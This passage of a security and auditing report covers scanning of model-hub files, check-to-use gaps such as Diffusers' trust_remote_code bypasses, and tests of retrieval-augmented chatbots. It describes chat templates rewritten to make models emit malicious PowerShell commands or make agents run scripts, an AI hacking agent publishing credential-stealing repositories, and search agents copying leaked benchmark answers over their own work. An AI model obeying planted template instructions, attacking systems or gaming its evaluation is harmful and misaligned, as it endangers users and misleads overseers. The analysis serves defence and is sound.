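Digregorio and colleagues tested a wider range of weaknesses. They installed old versions of Keras and PyTorch, or turned off protections, to recreate conditions before a vulnerability was discovered. RE-MOAT detected all 31 of their demonstration attacks, even though none of its rules referred to a particular vulnerability. While examining benign models, they noticed that one kind of Keras layer loads external files even in safe mode, and Keras's developers confirmed the problem.

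### What ModelShield found on the hubs

Ali and Case then ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own scanners had flagged six of these and some files of a seventh. ModelScan detected 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%.

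This comparison favours ModelShield, because Ali and Case chose the 41 models from its detections. A malicious model that ModelShield missed couldn't be in the set, even if every static tool had caught it. ModelShield's patterns at first missed one of the 41, the model that GPT-5.5 found.

Most of the 41 also look like tests of scanners. The names of 33 contain "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution), and ten names refer to bypassing ModelScan in particular, so ModelScan's low score is unsurprising.

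Ali and Case describe only two of the malicious models they found as real-world malware. One would have given an outsider control of the user's computer. It was presented as a language model that needed about 300 MB of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kB, so even checking its size would have raised suspicion. The other collected information about the computer and sent it to outside addresses, and Hugging Face's scanners had already flagged it. By 19 August, Ali and Case had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two cases of real-world malware.

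To check what ModelShield had missed, the researchers ran all four static scanners on a subset of 10,000 models. Between them, the scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed that eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the machine-learning library before their malicious code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further.

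This is a fairer test, although it favours the static tools, because a malicious model that none of them flagged couldn't be among the eight. The sample is also so small that five out of eight is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 25% and 90%.

### Why most alerts on a hub are false

Only eight of the 565 static alerts were correct, which is 1.4%, or one in about 70. The same scanners did much better on the 336 files because a quarter of those were malicious. Let p be the share of models that are malicious, r the share of malicious models that a tool detects, and f the share of benign models that it flags. The share of its alerts that are correct is then

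pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

In the 336-file test, PickleScan detected 94% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones, and 83% of its alerts were correct. If it had the same detection and false alarm rates on a hub where eight in 10,000 models were malicious, it would detect seven or eight malicious models and raise about 634 false alarms for every 10,000 models scanned. Only about 1.2% of its alerts would be correct.

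A hub could reduce the work by running only the models that a static scanner has flagged. ModelShield would need less than three hours to run the 565 flagged models, compared with about two days for all 10,000. It would confirm five of the eight malicious models, but people would still have to inspect the other 560 alerts to find the remaining three. The hub would also miss any malicious model that no static scanner had flagged.

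Running a model in isolation can still produce false alarms if the rules for judging its recorded behaviour are crude. ModelTracer, a 2024 system, flagged models that made certain system calls, such as those that open a network connection. Ali and Case report that 84% of the models it flagged were false alarms. Some benign models make these calls too, and Nambiar and colleagues show one that opens a connection within the user's own computer. In their main test, ModelTracer flagged none of 2,025 popular benign models. Both results can be correct because malicious models are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than detections.

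When Digregorio and colleagues retested ModelTracer, it also missed 47.5% of the files originally labelled malicious. The miss rate fell to 29% after they relabelled the harmless files among them.

RE-MOAT has the best published evidence of a low false-alarm rate. Its developers used it to load 77,974 files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. The developers left out another 10,815 files because packages were missing, and they didn't measure how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed.

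### Learning normal behaviour from examples

DynaHug learns to detect malicious models from examples instead of using handwritten patterns or lists. Nambiar and colleagues took popular models that do the same task, such as generating text, and counted the system calls each one made while loading. They then used these counts to train a one-class support vector machine, which learns the boundary of a single category from examples of it. DynaHug classifies models outside the boundary as malicious, so it needs hardly any malicious examples for training.

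In a test on text-generation models, DynaHug detected all 25 real malicious models and flagged one of 2,025 benign ones. It was less accurate on other tasks, flagging 28 of 2,004 benign text classifiers and detecting 13 of 17 malicious models for feature extraction (turning text into numbers for other programs). On a hub where eight of 10,000 models are malicious, the false-positive rate for text generation would produce about five false alarms, and the rate for text classifiers about 140.

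These results are hard to reconcile with Ali and Case's test, in which DynaHug flagged all 336 files. Ali and Case attribute this to DynaHug's training on text-generation models, whereas the files came from many libraries and tasks. That explanation may be incomplete, because DynaHug also gave a benign PyTorch model the same score as the malicious ones. The computer used may have contributed too. Nambiar and colleagues warn that the recordings vary with the software environment and the available hardware, so a boundary learned on one machine may be wrong on another. They also drew their benign models from the 5,625 most liked for each task, and obscure models may behave less uniformly.

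### What it would cost to run every model

ModelShield takes 17.8 seconds per model on average, while the static tools take between 0.2 and 5.6 seconds. One instance on a four-core virtual machine can therefore examine about 4,856 models a day. It would need about 434 days to examine Hugging Face's 2.1 million models, and 206 more for each additional million. A large hub could probably afford to run a hundred instances, which could examine the 2.1 million in less than five days.

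New uploads are easier to handle. The 105,000 Hugging Face models in the six-week scan amount to about 2,500 a day, roughly half of what one instance can process. Changes to existing models add to the workload, because a hub would have to run a model again whenever its owner replaced a file.

The timings also exclude download time. The models and datasets that Zhao and colleagues examined in 2024 totalled 179.4 TB, which would take almost 17 days to download at one gigabit per second. Hugging Face is larger now, but a hub could avoid much of the transfer by running the models in its own data centre.

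### What a run can't show

A recording covers only what happened during one run. Analysts of other malware have the same problem, and *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) notes that their runs are typically short and may miss behaviour that occurs only under particular conditions. ModelShield stops after 300 seconds, so code that waits longer before acting will look harmless.

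What a run reveals also depends on the input. Suppose custom code does something harmful only when the user's message contains a certain sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences, so a randomly generated message will almost certainly not contain the right one. An analyst who finds the condition by reading the code can supply the right input, which is one reason to combine a run with static review.

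Code can also check the date, and an analyst who changes the computer's clock has to guess which date to try. Other code may need a different operating system, as the four Windows files did, or a package that isn't installed. The analyst can repeat the run under more conditions, but each run takes more time and there are too many combinations to try them all.

Code that waits for a reply from another computer is also hard to test. With the network disconnected, the analyst can record the attempt to make contact but not what the code would have done with the reply. Leaving the network connected lets the analyst record how the code used that day's reply, but the other computer's owner can send a different one later.

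Malicious code might also detect monitoring and run harmlessly. RE-MOAT has no defence against this. Digregorio and colleagues know of no model file that does this, but attackers have had little reason to build one while most hubs rely on static scanners.

Saltmarsh's model, Plover, would be too big for ModelShield, which accepts files of up to 5 GB. Plover's seven billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 14 GB in a single file. If an auditor raises the limit and runs the model with its custom code, the recording will show the unpinned download that Bandit reported, including the address that Plover contacted. ModelShield will probably still pass the model, because many harmless models download files and a download alone matches none of its patterns, so the auditor has to read the recording to find the download. The recording won't show the effects of the chat template or the web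 search, because the random tokens bypass the template and ModelShield doesn't include the surrounding software that would send Plover's queries to the search company.

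## What happens when a component changes after it was checked?

Plover's custom code downloads a file without specifying a version. Suppose an auditor examines that file on Monday and its owner replaces it on Wednesday. Anyone who loads Plover on Thursday runs a file the auditor never saw, even though none of the five files in Saltmarsh's repository have changed since Monday.

The check-to-use gap is the time between checking a component and using it. Programmers usually encounter it in a single program that checks a file and opens it a moment later, and they call the fault a "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaw. With models, the gap can last for months because the person who checks a repository and the person who loads it are often strangers. A short gap can also be dangerous, and one case below involves a gap of about 0.3 seconds.

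All the cases date from 2026. Three concern malicious repositories, and the other concerns flaws that researchers found in widely used software.

### A repository that points elsewhere

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation on Hugging Face under the name `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), its description was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

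The script printed fake training results as a decoy. It then fetched a command from a public web page where anyone can post text, and passed it to PowerShell, a Windows program that runs typed commands. Further downloads followed, ending with a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers could switch to a different payload without modifying the repository (The Hacker News, 2026).

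Some evidence suggests that the outside content did change. HiddenLayer reports that one of the later scripts varied slightly over time, and that the server supplying it had delivered a different malicious program on 26 April. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly identical loaders that fetched their command from the same page. One edit to that page could have changed what all seven repositories did, without a new commit in any of them.

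HiddenLayer doesn't report whether Hugging Face's scanners flagged the loader. The CyberSec Guru's *Malicious “OpenAI Privacy Filter” Hits #1 on Hugging Face* argues that the scanners mostly examine model weights, so malicious code in ordinary scripts could go undetected. The article is a weak source, but its explanation fits Siddiq and colleagues' finding that four malware scanners flagged none of the custom code they tested.

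A person who read the loader would have had good reason to reject it, because the code switched off a security check on the connection, disguised the web address, and ran whatever came back. The reader could have decided this without knowing what the page would contain the following week. A loader that fetches something plausible, such as a vocabulary file, would be much harder to judge, because many harmless models do the same.

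Running the loader in isolation would have given different results on different computers. On Linux, which ModelShield uses, the PowerShell step fails silently, so a recording would contain the visit to the web page but no theft. HiddenLayer recorded the final program sending out data from a sandbox (an isolated test environment), even though that program checks for sandboxes and virtual machines. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no model file that tries to detect monitoring. In this case, the detection code was in a program that the loader fetched, so examining the repository's files could not have found it.

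### A dormant file and a later edit

GGUF is a file format popular with people who run language models on their own computers. A single GGUF file holds the weights, settings and chat template. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a 26 November scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

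One account, Mir2k, had published two GGUF models with a Windows program attached after the weights. The beginning of a GGUF file lists the location of each block of weights, and loading software reads only those parts. The program therefore didn't affect either model, and it couldn't start by itself.

On 26 November, the account's owner rewrote both chat templates to instruct the model to begin every answer with a PowerShell command. If a user copied and ran the command, it would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it, giving an outsider control of the computer. An auditor who read the templates when the models first appeared would reportedly have found nothing wrong with them.

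The published accounts date the earlier steps differently. Düzgün says only that the owner changed the templates days after planting the program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) says that the owner created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty placeholders, and uploaded the two models with clean templates. (A RAT is a remote access trojan, the kind of program hidden in these files.) Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, dates the uploads to 22 and 24 November and says that the owner rewrote the templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. The accounts are compatible if the owner created both repositories on the 22nd but filled one of them two days later. The program would then have been dormant for two to four days.

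Both articles retell Düzgün's report, so they don't confirm it independently. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) also compared the hash of a model on Ollama, another service that distributes models, with a hash Düzgün had published, and the two matched. But that model came from the other account, whose templates tried to make AI agents download and run a script. The sequence of events in the Mir2k repositories, which matters most here, remains one researcher's finding.

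According to Faisal, antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files in Düzgün's tests. Düzgün explains that one copy of the program was compressed, which removes the byte patterns scanners look for. The other copy was followed by filler, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it.

A scanner can detect leftover data without recognising the program, by working out where the weights should end and comparing that position with the length of the file. Düzgün released gguf-radar, a tool that checks for leftover data and suspicious templates without running anything. The safetensors loader already rejects files with leftover data. If Hugging Face had applied the same rule to GGUF files, it could have caught both models while their templates were still clean.

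The templates are harder to judge automatically. JFrog warns about GGUF templates that run code on the user's computer, but says this works only with old versions of one loading library. Mir2k's templates only added text for the model to follow, so they didn't need to run code. Pillar Security (2025) had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates more than a year earlier.

Pillar Security also warned that Hugging Face's web page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. According to *Chat Template Editor*, a tool hosted on Hugging Face, the site's interface returns the template from one arbitrary GGUF file in the repository, which may not be the file the user loads. An auditor should therefore read the template inside the downloaded file.

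Reading templates on this scale looks feasible. According to Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, Hugging Face hosted over 180,000 quantized models (models compressed to need less memory) in January 2026, but they shared only around 2,600 distinct chat templates. A hub could review each distinct template once, and then only new ones. Mir2k's edited templates would have been new, so they would have gone to a reviewer.

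### A check and a load that read different things

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for running models that generate images, video and audio. Like Transformers, it is supposed to refuse to run a repository's custom code unless the user sets `trust_remote_code`. Zaban and Shani (2026) showed in *FaceHugger* that a malicious repository could get around this protection.

When a user loaded a model, Diffusers first downloaded the files and checked whether the repository specified custom code to run. It later read the configuration again and decided which code to run. Only the download step enforced the user's choice about whether to allow custom code, so if the two steps found different things, code could run without permission. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* gives the same cause.

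One flaw, CVE-2026-45804, depended on timing. Diffusers downloaded the configuration, checked it, and then made a separate request for the rest of the repository. Unless the user had pinned a revision, each request fetched the newest one. If the owner changed the configuration between the two requests, Diffusers would check the old version and run code named in the new one. (OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) describes the same flaw from the user's side, as a cached folder that can change after the check.)

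Zaban and Shani measured the time between the two requests at about 0.3 seconds. An attacker could hardly hit that window for a chosen victim, but could briefly change a popular repository, restore it, and repeat. If 10,000 people a day download a repository for the first time, at an even rate, an average of 0.035 of them will be in any given 0.3-second window, so the attacker would catch about one person for every 29 changes. Anyone who already had all the files in the local cache would be safe, because Diffusers would skip the second request.

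Scanning every commit would be of limited use here because most static scans take longer than 0.3 seconds and would finish after the window had closed. A late alert could still reveal the attempt, provided the hub scanned the altered commit and not the restored version that replaced it.

Zaban and Shani describe four other ways around the protection, three of which a GitHub user called Vancir had reported. None of them requires precise timing:

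- The checking step and the loading step used different rules to recognise custom code, so a file with a certain name counted as code only in the loading step.
- If the user took custom code from a second repository, Diffusers looked for the code in the first repository and found none.
- If the user loaded a model from a local folder but took custom code from the hub, Diffusers skipped the download step and its check.
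- It also skipped the check if the custom code was already in the local folder.

Zaban and Shani trace all five to a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. That label is a little misleading for these four, because they would work even if nobody changed a file during loading.

Hugging Face released Diffusers 0.38.0, which fixed the flaws by moving the check to the point where the code loads. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates it to 1 May. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) reproduces a US government assessment that records a proof of concept for the timing flaw. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) listed no evidence of real attacks as of 27 November.

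The researchers found a similar problem in Transformers, the library that loads Plover. It affects users who have already agreed to run a repository's code. Some loading routes look up the newest revision again before fetching the code file, so a user who has read and approved one version may run another. Transformers prints a warning when this happens but runs the code anyway. Zaban and Shani say that Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw but don't mention a fix.

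### A package with no model in it

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's 24 November report on 13 Hugging Face repositories that JFrog believed an AI agent had published. The first fake model, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, contained code for stealing passwords and access keys from the computer that loaded it. Its configuration pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template tried to run commands.

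Current software blocks much of this by default. PyTorch's weights-only loader rejects the pickles, Transformers runs the template in a sandbox, and the Python files run only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. But some servers process templates without a sandbox, so the template could still have worked there.

Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This repository had no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. A pickle scanner had nothing to examine because the malicious code was in ordinary Python files.

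JFrog attributes the campaign to an agent because the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the first upload and published the agent's keys and task list. These identified the software as ARTEX, an offensive hacking agent running on the language model GPT-5.4. JFrog hasn't identified the person directing it. Between the two fake models, the account also uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how software loads a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. An agent can run such experiments with little effort, so a hub should expect attackers to find gaps in its scanning faster than they used to.

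Strictly speaking, this case isn't a check-to-use gap, because nothing changed after the check. The malicious files were there from the start, but the scanners didn't recognise them. The result for users is much the same, because they can't judge the code that runs by the absence of a warning.

A hub could flag any supposed language model that has no weights. It couldn't reject them all, because some legitimate repositories contain only a tokenizer or a script that loads weights from elsewhere. Someone would have to read the code in the flagged repositories.

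Network monitoring might not have revealed the theft either. The code sent the stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, so a rule that allowed connections only to Hugging Face would have let it through. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing model-loading servers to download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

### Which check would have caught each case

Nobody has run every check on all four cases, so most of the answers in this table are inferences from how the attacks worked. The Diffusers flaws have two rows because pinning stops only the flaw that depends on timing.

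| Case | Scan at upload | Rescan at every edit | Run in isolation | Pinned revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False privacy filter | Only if it covered ordinary scripts, and then it would find the loader but not the payload | No, because the outside page could change without an edit | Yes on Windows, if the page supplied the harmful command that day | No |
| Mir2k's GGUF models | Only if it looked for data after the weights | Yes, if it examined templates | No, because loading the model did no harm | Yes, if the revision predated 26 November, but the dormant program would still be on the disk |
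| Diffusers, change during loading | No, because the harmful version came later | Usually too late | Only if the run coincided with the change | Yes |
| Diffusers, other four flaws | Only if it covered all the Python code, including any in a second repository | Only under the same condition | Probably, if the run used an affected version and the same settings as the user | No, if the pinned revision contained the harmful code |
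| Fake model without weights | Only if it covered custom code | No better than the first scan | Probably, if the run allowed custom code and there was something to steal | No |

To catch the Mir2k models, Hugging Face's antivirus scan needed a rule that could recognise a suspicious template. Scanning more often wouldn't have been enough, because the scan already runs on every commit and should have run on the edits of 26 November.

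For the Mir2k models, an ordinary test conversation would have been a better way to detect the edit than recording what the model did to the computer. After the edit, every answer was supposed to begin with a PowerShell command, which even an inexperienced tester would probably notice. ModelShield would miss the command because it bypasses the chat template.

### What a pinned revision leaves open

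A pin can't make files safe, so a user who pinned a Mir2k model after 26 November would load the malicious template indefinitely. A pin also doesn't cover the software that loads the files, so someone with a pinned model and an old version of Diffusers would still be exposed to the four flaws that don't depend on timing.

Pinning a commit also doesn't freeze what its files download. If a Python file in the repository contains a web address, the commit's hash covers the address but not the content found there. Someone else may even gain control of the address, for example by registering the account name after its owner deletes the account.

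An honest publisher can extend the pin to the downloaded file by writing the file's hash into the code and having the code reject any download with a different hash. Since the expected hash is part of the pinned code, nobody can change the download without the user noticing. If the downloaded file fetches something else, that needs a hash too. Saltmarsh could avoid all this by keeping a copy of Plover's downloaded file in the repository.

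Such a comparison doesn't help against a dishonest publisher, who can leave it out or fake it. In the false privacy filter, the function that fetched the malicious command had a name suggesting it verified a checksum (a value, such as a hash, for detecting changes in a file). An auditor therefore has to read what such a function does. Users can protect themselves by downloading a pinned revision and disconnecting the computer from the network before loading it. A model that depends on further downloads will then fail, and the user can find out what it tried to fetch.

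Even an honest publisher can't extend the pin this way to Plover's live web search, because nobody can record a hash of pages that don't exist yet.

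## How do auditors test a model that reads outside data?

An auditor who can't pin the pages that Plover reads can still test how it responds to different kinds of page. The scans and isolated runs described so far mostly check for harm to the computer, whereas this test checks the model's answers. Auditors usually ask the model several hundred questions and count the bad answers. They also have to decide what the model should read while it answers.

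### Snapshot tests and live tests

In a snapshot test, the auditor saves a set of documents and lets the model read only those. Another auditor with the same documents and weights can repeat the test years later, though the answers will vary a little because language models usually choose each word partly at random. In a live test, the model searches the real web. Nobody can repeat a live test exactly, because the pages and their search rankings change.

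An auditor can set up a snapshot in two ways. One is to attach chosen documents to each question, which leaves the search step out of the test. The other is to store a whole collection, such as a copy of Wikipedia, and let the system search it, which also tests the search software. A stored collection is less suitable for Plover, because Plover writes its own queries and may look for a page that nobody saved.

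A snapshot test covers only the documents the auditor thought to include. A live test can turn up pages the auditor did not anticipate, but if the result changes a month later, the auditor can't tell why. It therefore makes sense to run the live test first, save every query and page, and later replay the saved pages as a snapshot test of what the model encountered.

### Crossing models with document sets

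Suppose Plover gives harmful answers to 5% of the questions in a live test. The cause could be the model, the pages it read, or the combination. Auditors can separate these with a crossed design, in which every model answers the same questions under each condition, typically with no documents, with harmless ones and with misleading ones.

Auditors can measure the share of harmful answers a model gives with no documents, with harmless documents and with misleading documents. The change from no documents to harmless ones is the effect of reading documents at all, and the change from harmless to misleading ones is the effect of their bad content. If the second change is much larger for one model than for another, that model is easier to mislead. The harmless and misleading documents should be about equally long and on the same topics, or the comparison will partly measure length or topic.

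The "models" can also be two configurations of the same model. For instance, an auditor could run Plover on each of the three document sets, once with its original template and once with the new one that tells it to prefer search results. This would show whether misleading pages do more damage under the new template.

These rates also help to predict what will happen in use. If q is the share of questions for which the search returns bad documents, the overall rate of harmful answers is

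h = q·h_bad + (1 − q)·h_ok

where h_bad and h_ok are the rates with bad and with acceptable documents. A snapshot test can estimate h_bad and h_ok, but only a live test can estimate q.

### How harmless documents can lead to harmful answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents and adding them to a model's input. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without documents. For each question, search software picked the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and the researchers instructed the model to use only those. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

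Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when given documents. An and colleagues also had two models judge the documents, and counted a set as unsafe if both models objected to the same document in it. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
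| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Only 5.3% of the document sets were unsafe. For Llama-3-8B, the formula above gives 0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9%, or about 9.2%, which is the overall rate An and colleagues report. Removing every unsafe document would therefore have reduced the rate only to about 7.9%, still far above 0.3%.

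An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous information from its own training, despite an instruction in the prompt to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training rarely covers summarising sources, so the model treats the request as ordinary research.

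Gemma-7B seemed to be an exception only because it was bad at the task. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%. An auditor should include some harmless questions to tell whether a model is careful or merely incapable.

The study has some weaknesses as a crossed design. The search software chose the documents, and the questions that brought up unsafe ones were mostly about malware, so part of the gap between 7.9% and 31.5% may come from the questions rather than the documents. The prompt without documents also had different instructions, which may explain part of the rise from 0.3%. Some of the "safe" documents may have been useful to a wrongdoer, because a document counted as unsafe only if both judges objected.

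Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) dealt with the first problem in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by attaching documents to each question themselves. They used 346 dangerous questions whose answers are on Wikipedia and tested four conditions: no documents, random documents, documents on the same topic without the answer, and documents with the answer. The table shows how often each model answered the dangerous questions correctly.

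| Model | No documents | Random | On topic | With the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

With the same documents, adding the answer raised Qwen's rate by 67 points and Llama's by 35, so an auditor couldn't have predicted either increase from the documents alone.

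Correct answers aren't always harmful, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three automated judges rate the harm and used the majority rating. All five models gave the most harmful answers when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were only on topic, three models gave harmful answers at roughly their normal rate or below it, Phi's rate was slightly higher than normal, and Qwen's was clearly higher. In one case, Qwen said that the documents lacked the information and then supplied it from memory.

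This only partly confirms the earlier finding. Harmless documents can make a model less safe, but the newer study found a clear effect in one of five models, whereas An and colleagues found it in most of theirs. The two studies used different models, questions and judges, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. Both used models that are small or old by late-2026 standards, and the newer study ran each test only once.

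Every model was safer with random documents than with none, partly because the models replied that the documents didn't contain the answer. A model can give that reply without recognising that the request is dangerous, and the protection would disappear once the search found something relevant. An auditor who used random pages as the harmless set could wrongly conclude that retrieval improves safety.

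The judges are another source of error. One pair agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, but the other two pairs scored only 0.47 and 0.48. On questions about fraud, one judge flagged 0.2% of answers and another 16.2%. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that all the judges showed similar trends, so a comparison between conditions is more reliable than any single rate.

Auditors also need to repeat adversarial tests with documents. An and colleagues used automated methods to find prompts that made Llama-3-8B, running without documents, answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Most of those prompts failed once the model had documents to read. When they searched for prompts using a fixed set of documents, the resulting prompts often caused different documents to be retrieved and worked less well.

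### Audits of chatbots that search the web

Neither study used misleading documents, since both relied on Wikipedia. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has repeatedly run live tests of whether chatbots repeat false claims. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) reports that NewsGuard tests each chatbot on ten false claims, using three prompts per claim: a neutral one, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious one designed to get around safeguards. An audit of ten chatbots therefore produces 300 answers.

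| Edition | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% |
| December 2024 | 40.33% | 21.67% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% |

The August figures led to the headline of NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). (The shares of unanswered prompts for those months come from Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*.) Between the two audits, developers gave the chatbots web access and made them answer more prompts, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard's audit can't separate the effects of these two changes, but a rough estimate is possible. In August 2024, the chatbots answered 69% of prompts and repeated the false claim on 18% of all prompts, which is 26% of those they answered. If they had answered every prompt at that error rate, the overall figure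 would have been 26%. Fewer refusals could therefore account for about 8 points of the 17-point increase, provided the unanswered prompts were no harder than the rest. Web search, newer models or a different set of claims could account for the other 9.

The doubling also depends on the starting month. The December 2024 edition of *Monthly AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (Sadeghi, 2024) has a higher rate than August 2025. The three hundred answers concern only ten claims, and if one claim is unusually believable, many chatbots will repeat it. The rate can therefore change a lot between editions just because NewsGuard picked different claims.

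In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same 11 again in May 2026, but its summary of that edition doesn't include a rate. The January rate is lower than the August 2025 rate, but such a small difference is weak evidence of improvement.

Results for individual chatbots are even less certain, because each gives only 30 answers. The Decoder reports error rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini in August 2025, which means three and five bad answers. In August 2024, Perplexity debunked every claim it was given, but a year later it repeated almost half. That change is too large to be chance, but Dataconomy points out that NewsGuard's report doesn't explain it. If NewsGuard had saved the pages Perplexity read both times, it could have checked whether Perplexity was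 finding worse sources or handling similar ones worse.

A more recent test had a better result. NPR and two NewsGuard researchers asked chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did surprisingly well, but that the AI summaries above some search results called for more caution. A company's search summaries may therefore be less reliable than its chatbot.

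### Gaps in coverage or deliberate seeding

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, and found that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Some commentators took this as evidence of "LLM grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with text so that language models will pick it up.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagree in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* In their small study, chatbots repeated false claims in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, mostly to debunk them. These references were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream news outlets had barely covered (Al Jazeera, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*). The researchers conclude that the problem is data voids, topics with so little reliable coverage that a chatbot finds little besides unreliable sources.

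The two rates aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard's standard method includes leading and malicious prompts, which should produce more false answers than ordinary questions do. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search (*Additional methodological details appendix*, 2025), so some answers may have come from the model's memory.

Both explanations may also be right. Riddle argues that the academic findings don't contradict NewsGuard's, because propaganda does best on obscure topics, where few other sources compete with it. Lawfare likewise treats accidental exposure and deliberate seeding as separate causes that both occur. I find this persuasive, since a propagandist trying to influence chatbots would do well to pick a topic nobody else has written about.

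A snapshot test could help show whether a model repeats propaganda because reliable coverage is missing or because there are so many propaganda pages. An auditor could give the model several propaganda pages on an obscure topic, then the same pages with one reliable article added. If missing coverage is the main problem, the extra article should remove most of the false answers. The auditor could then add more propaganda pages to see whether volume alone can outweigh the article. A live audit can't make these comparisons, because the auditor doesn't control what is on the web. The result would affect the remedy, since publishing reliable articles fills a gap in coverage but may do little against a large number of copies.

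### When a model finds the answers to its own test

A model under a live test may also find the test itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks, which are standard question sets for comparing models. Users had uploaded copies of these benchmarks, with answers, to Hugging Face. The agents found such copies for about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions by experts, and for between 1% and 4% of the questions in the other two benchmarks. In some logs, an agent discarded its own calculation in favour of the answer it had found.

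To measure how much access to Hugging Face helped, Han and colleagues blocked it and ran the leaked questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Comparing accuracy on leaked and other questions wouldn't have shown the size of the effect, because the leaked questions might have been easier.

If a share c of the questions leaks, and finding the answers raises accuracy on those questions by g percentage points, the overall score rises by c × g points. For Humanity's Last Exam, c is 0.034 and g is 15, if the 15% means percentage points, so the gain is about half a point. A gain this small matters only when the leading models' scores are close. Han and colleagues mention two OpenAI models that were 2.2 points apart.

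The true effect may be larger, because the check recognised only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. Scores fell on two of the three benchmarks when the search was limited to pages from before the benchmark's release. The drop suggests leaks elsewhere, although the limit also removes legitimate pages. In contrast, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved anything from Hugging Face.

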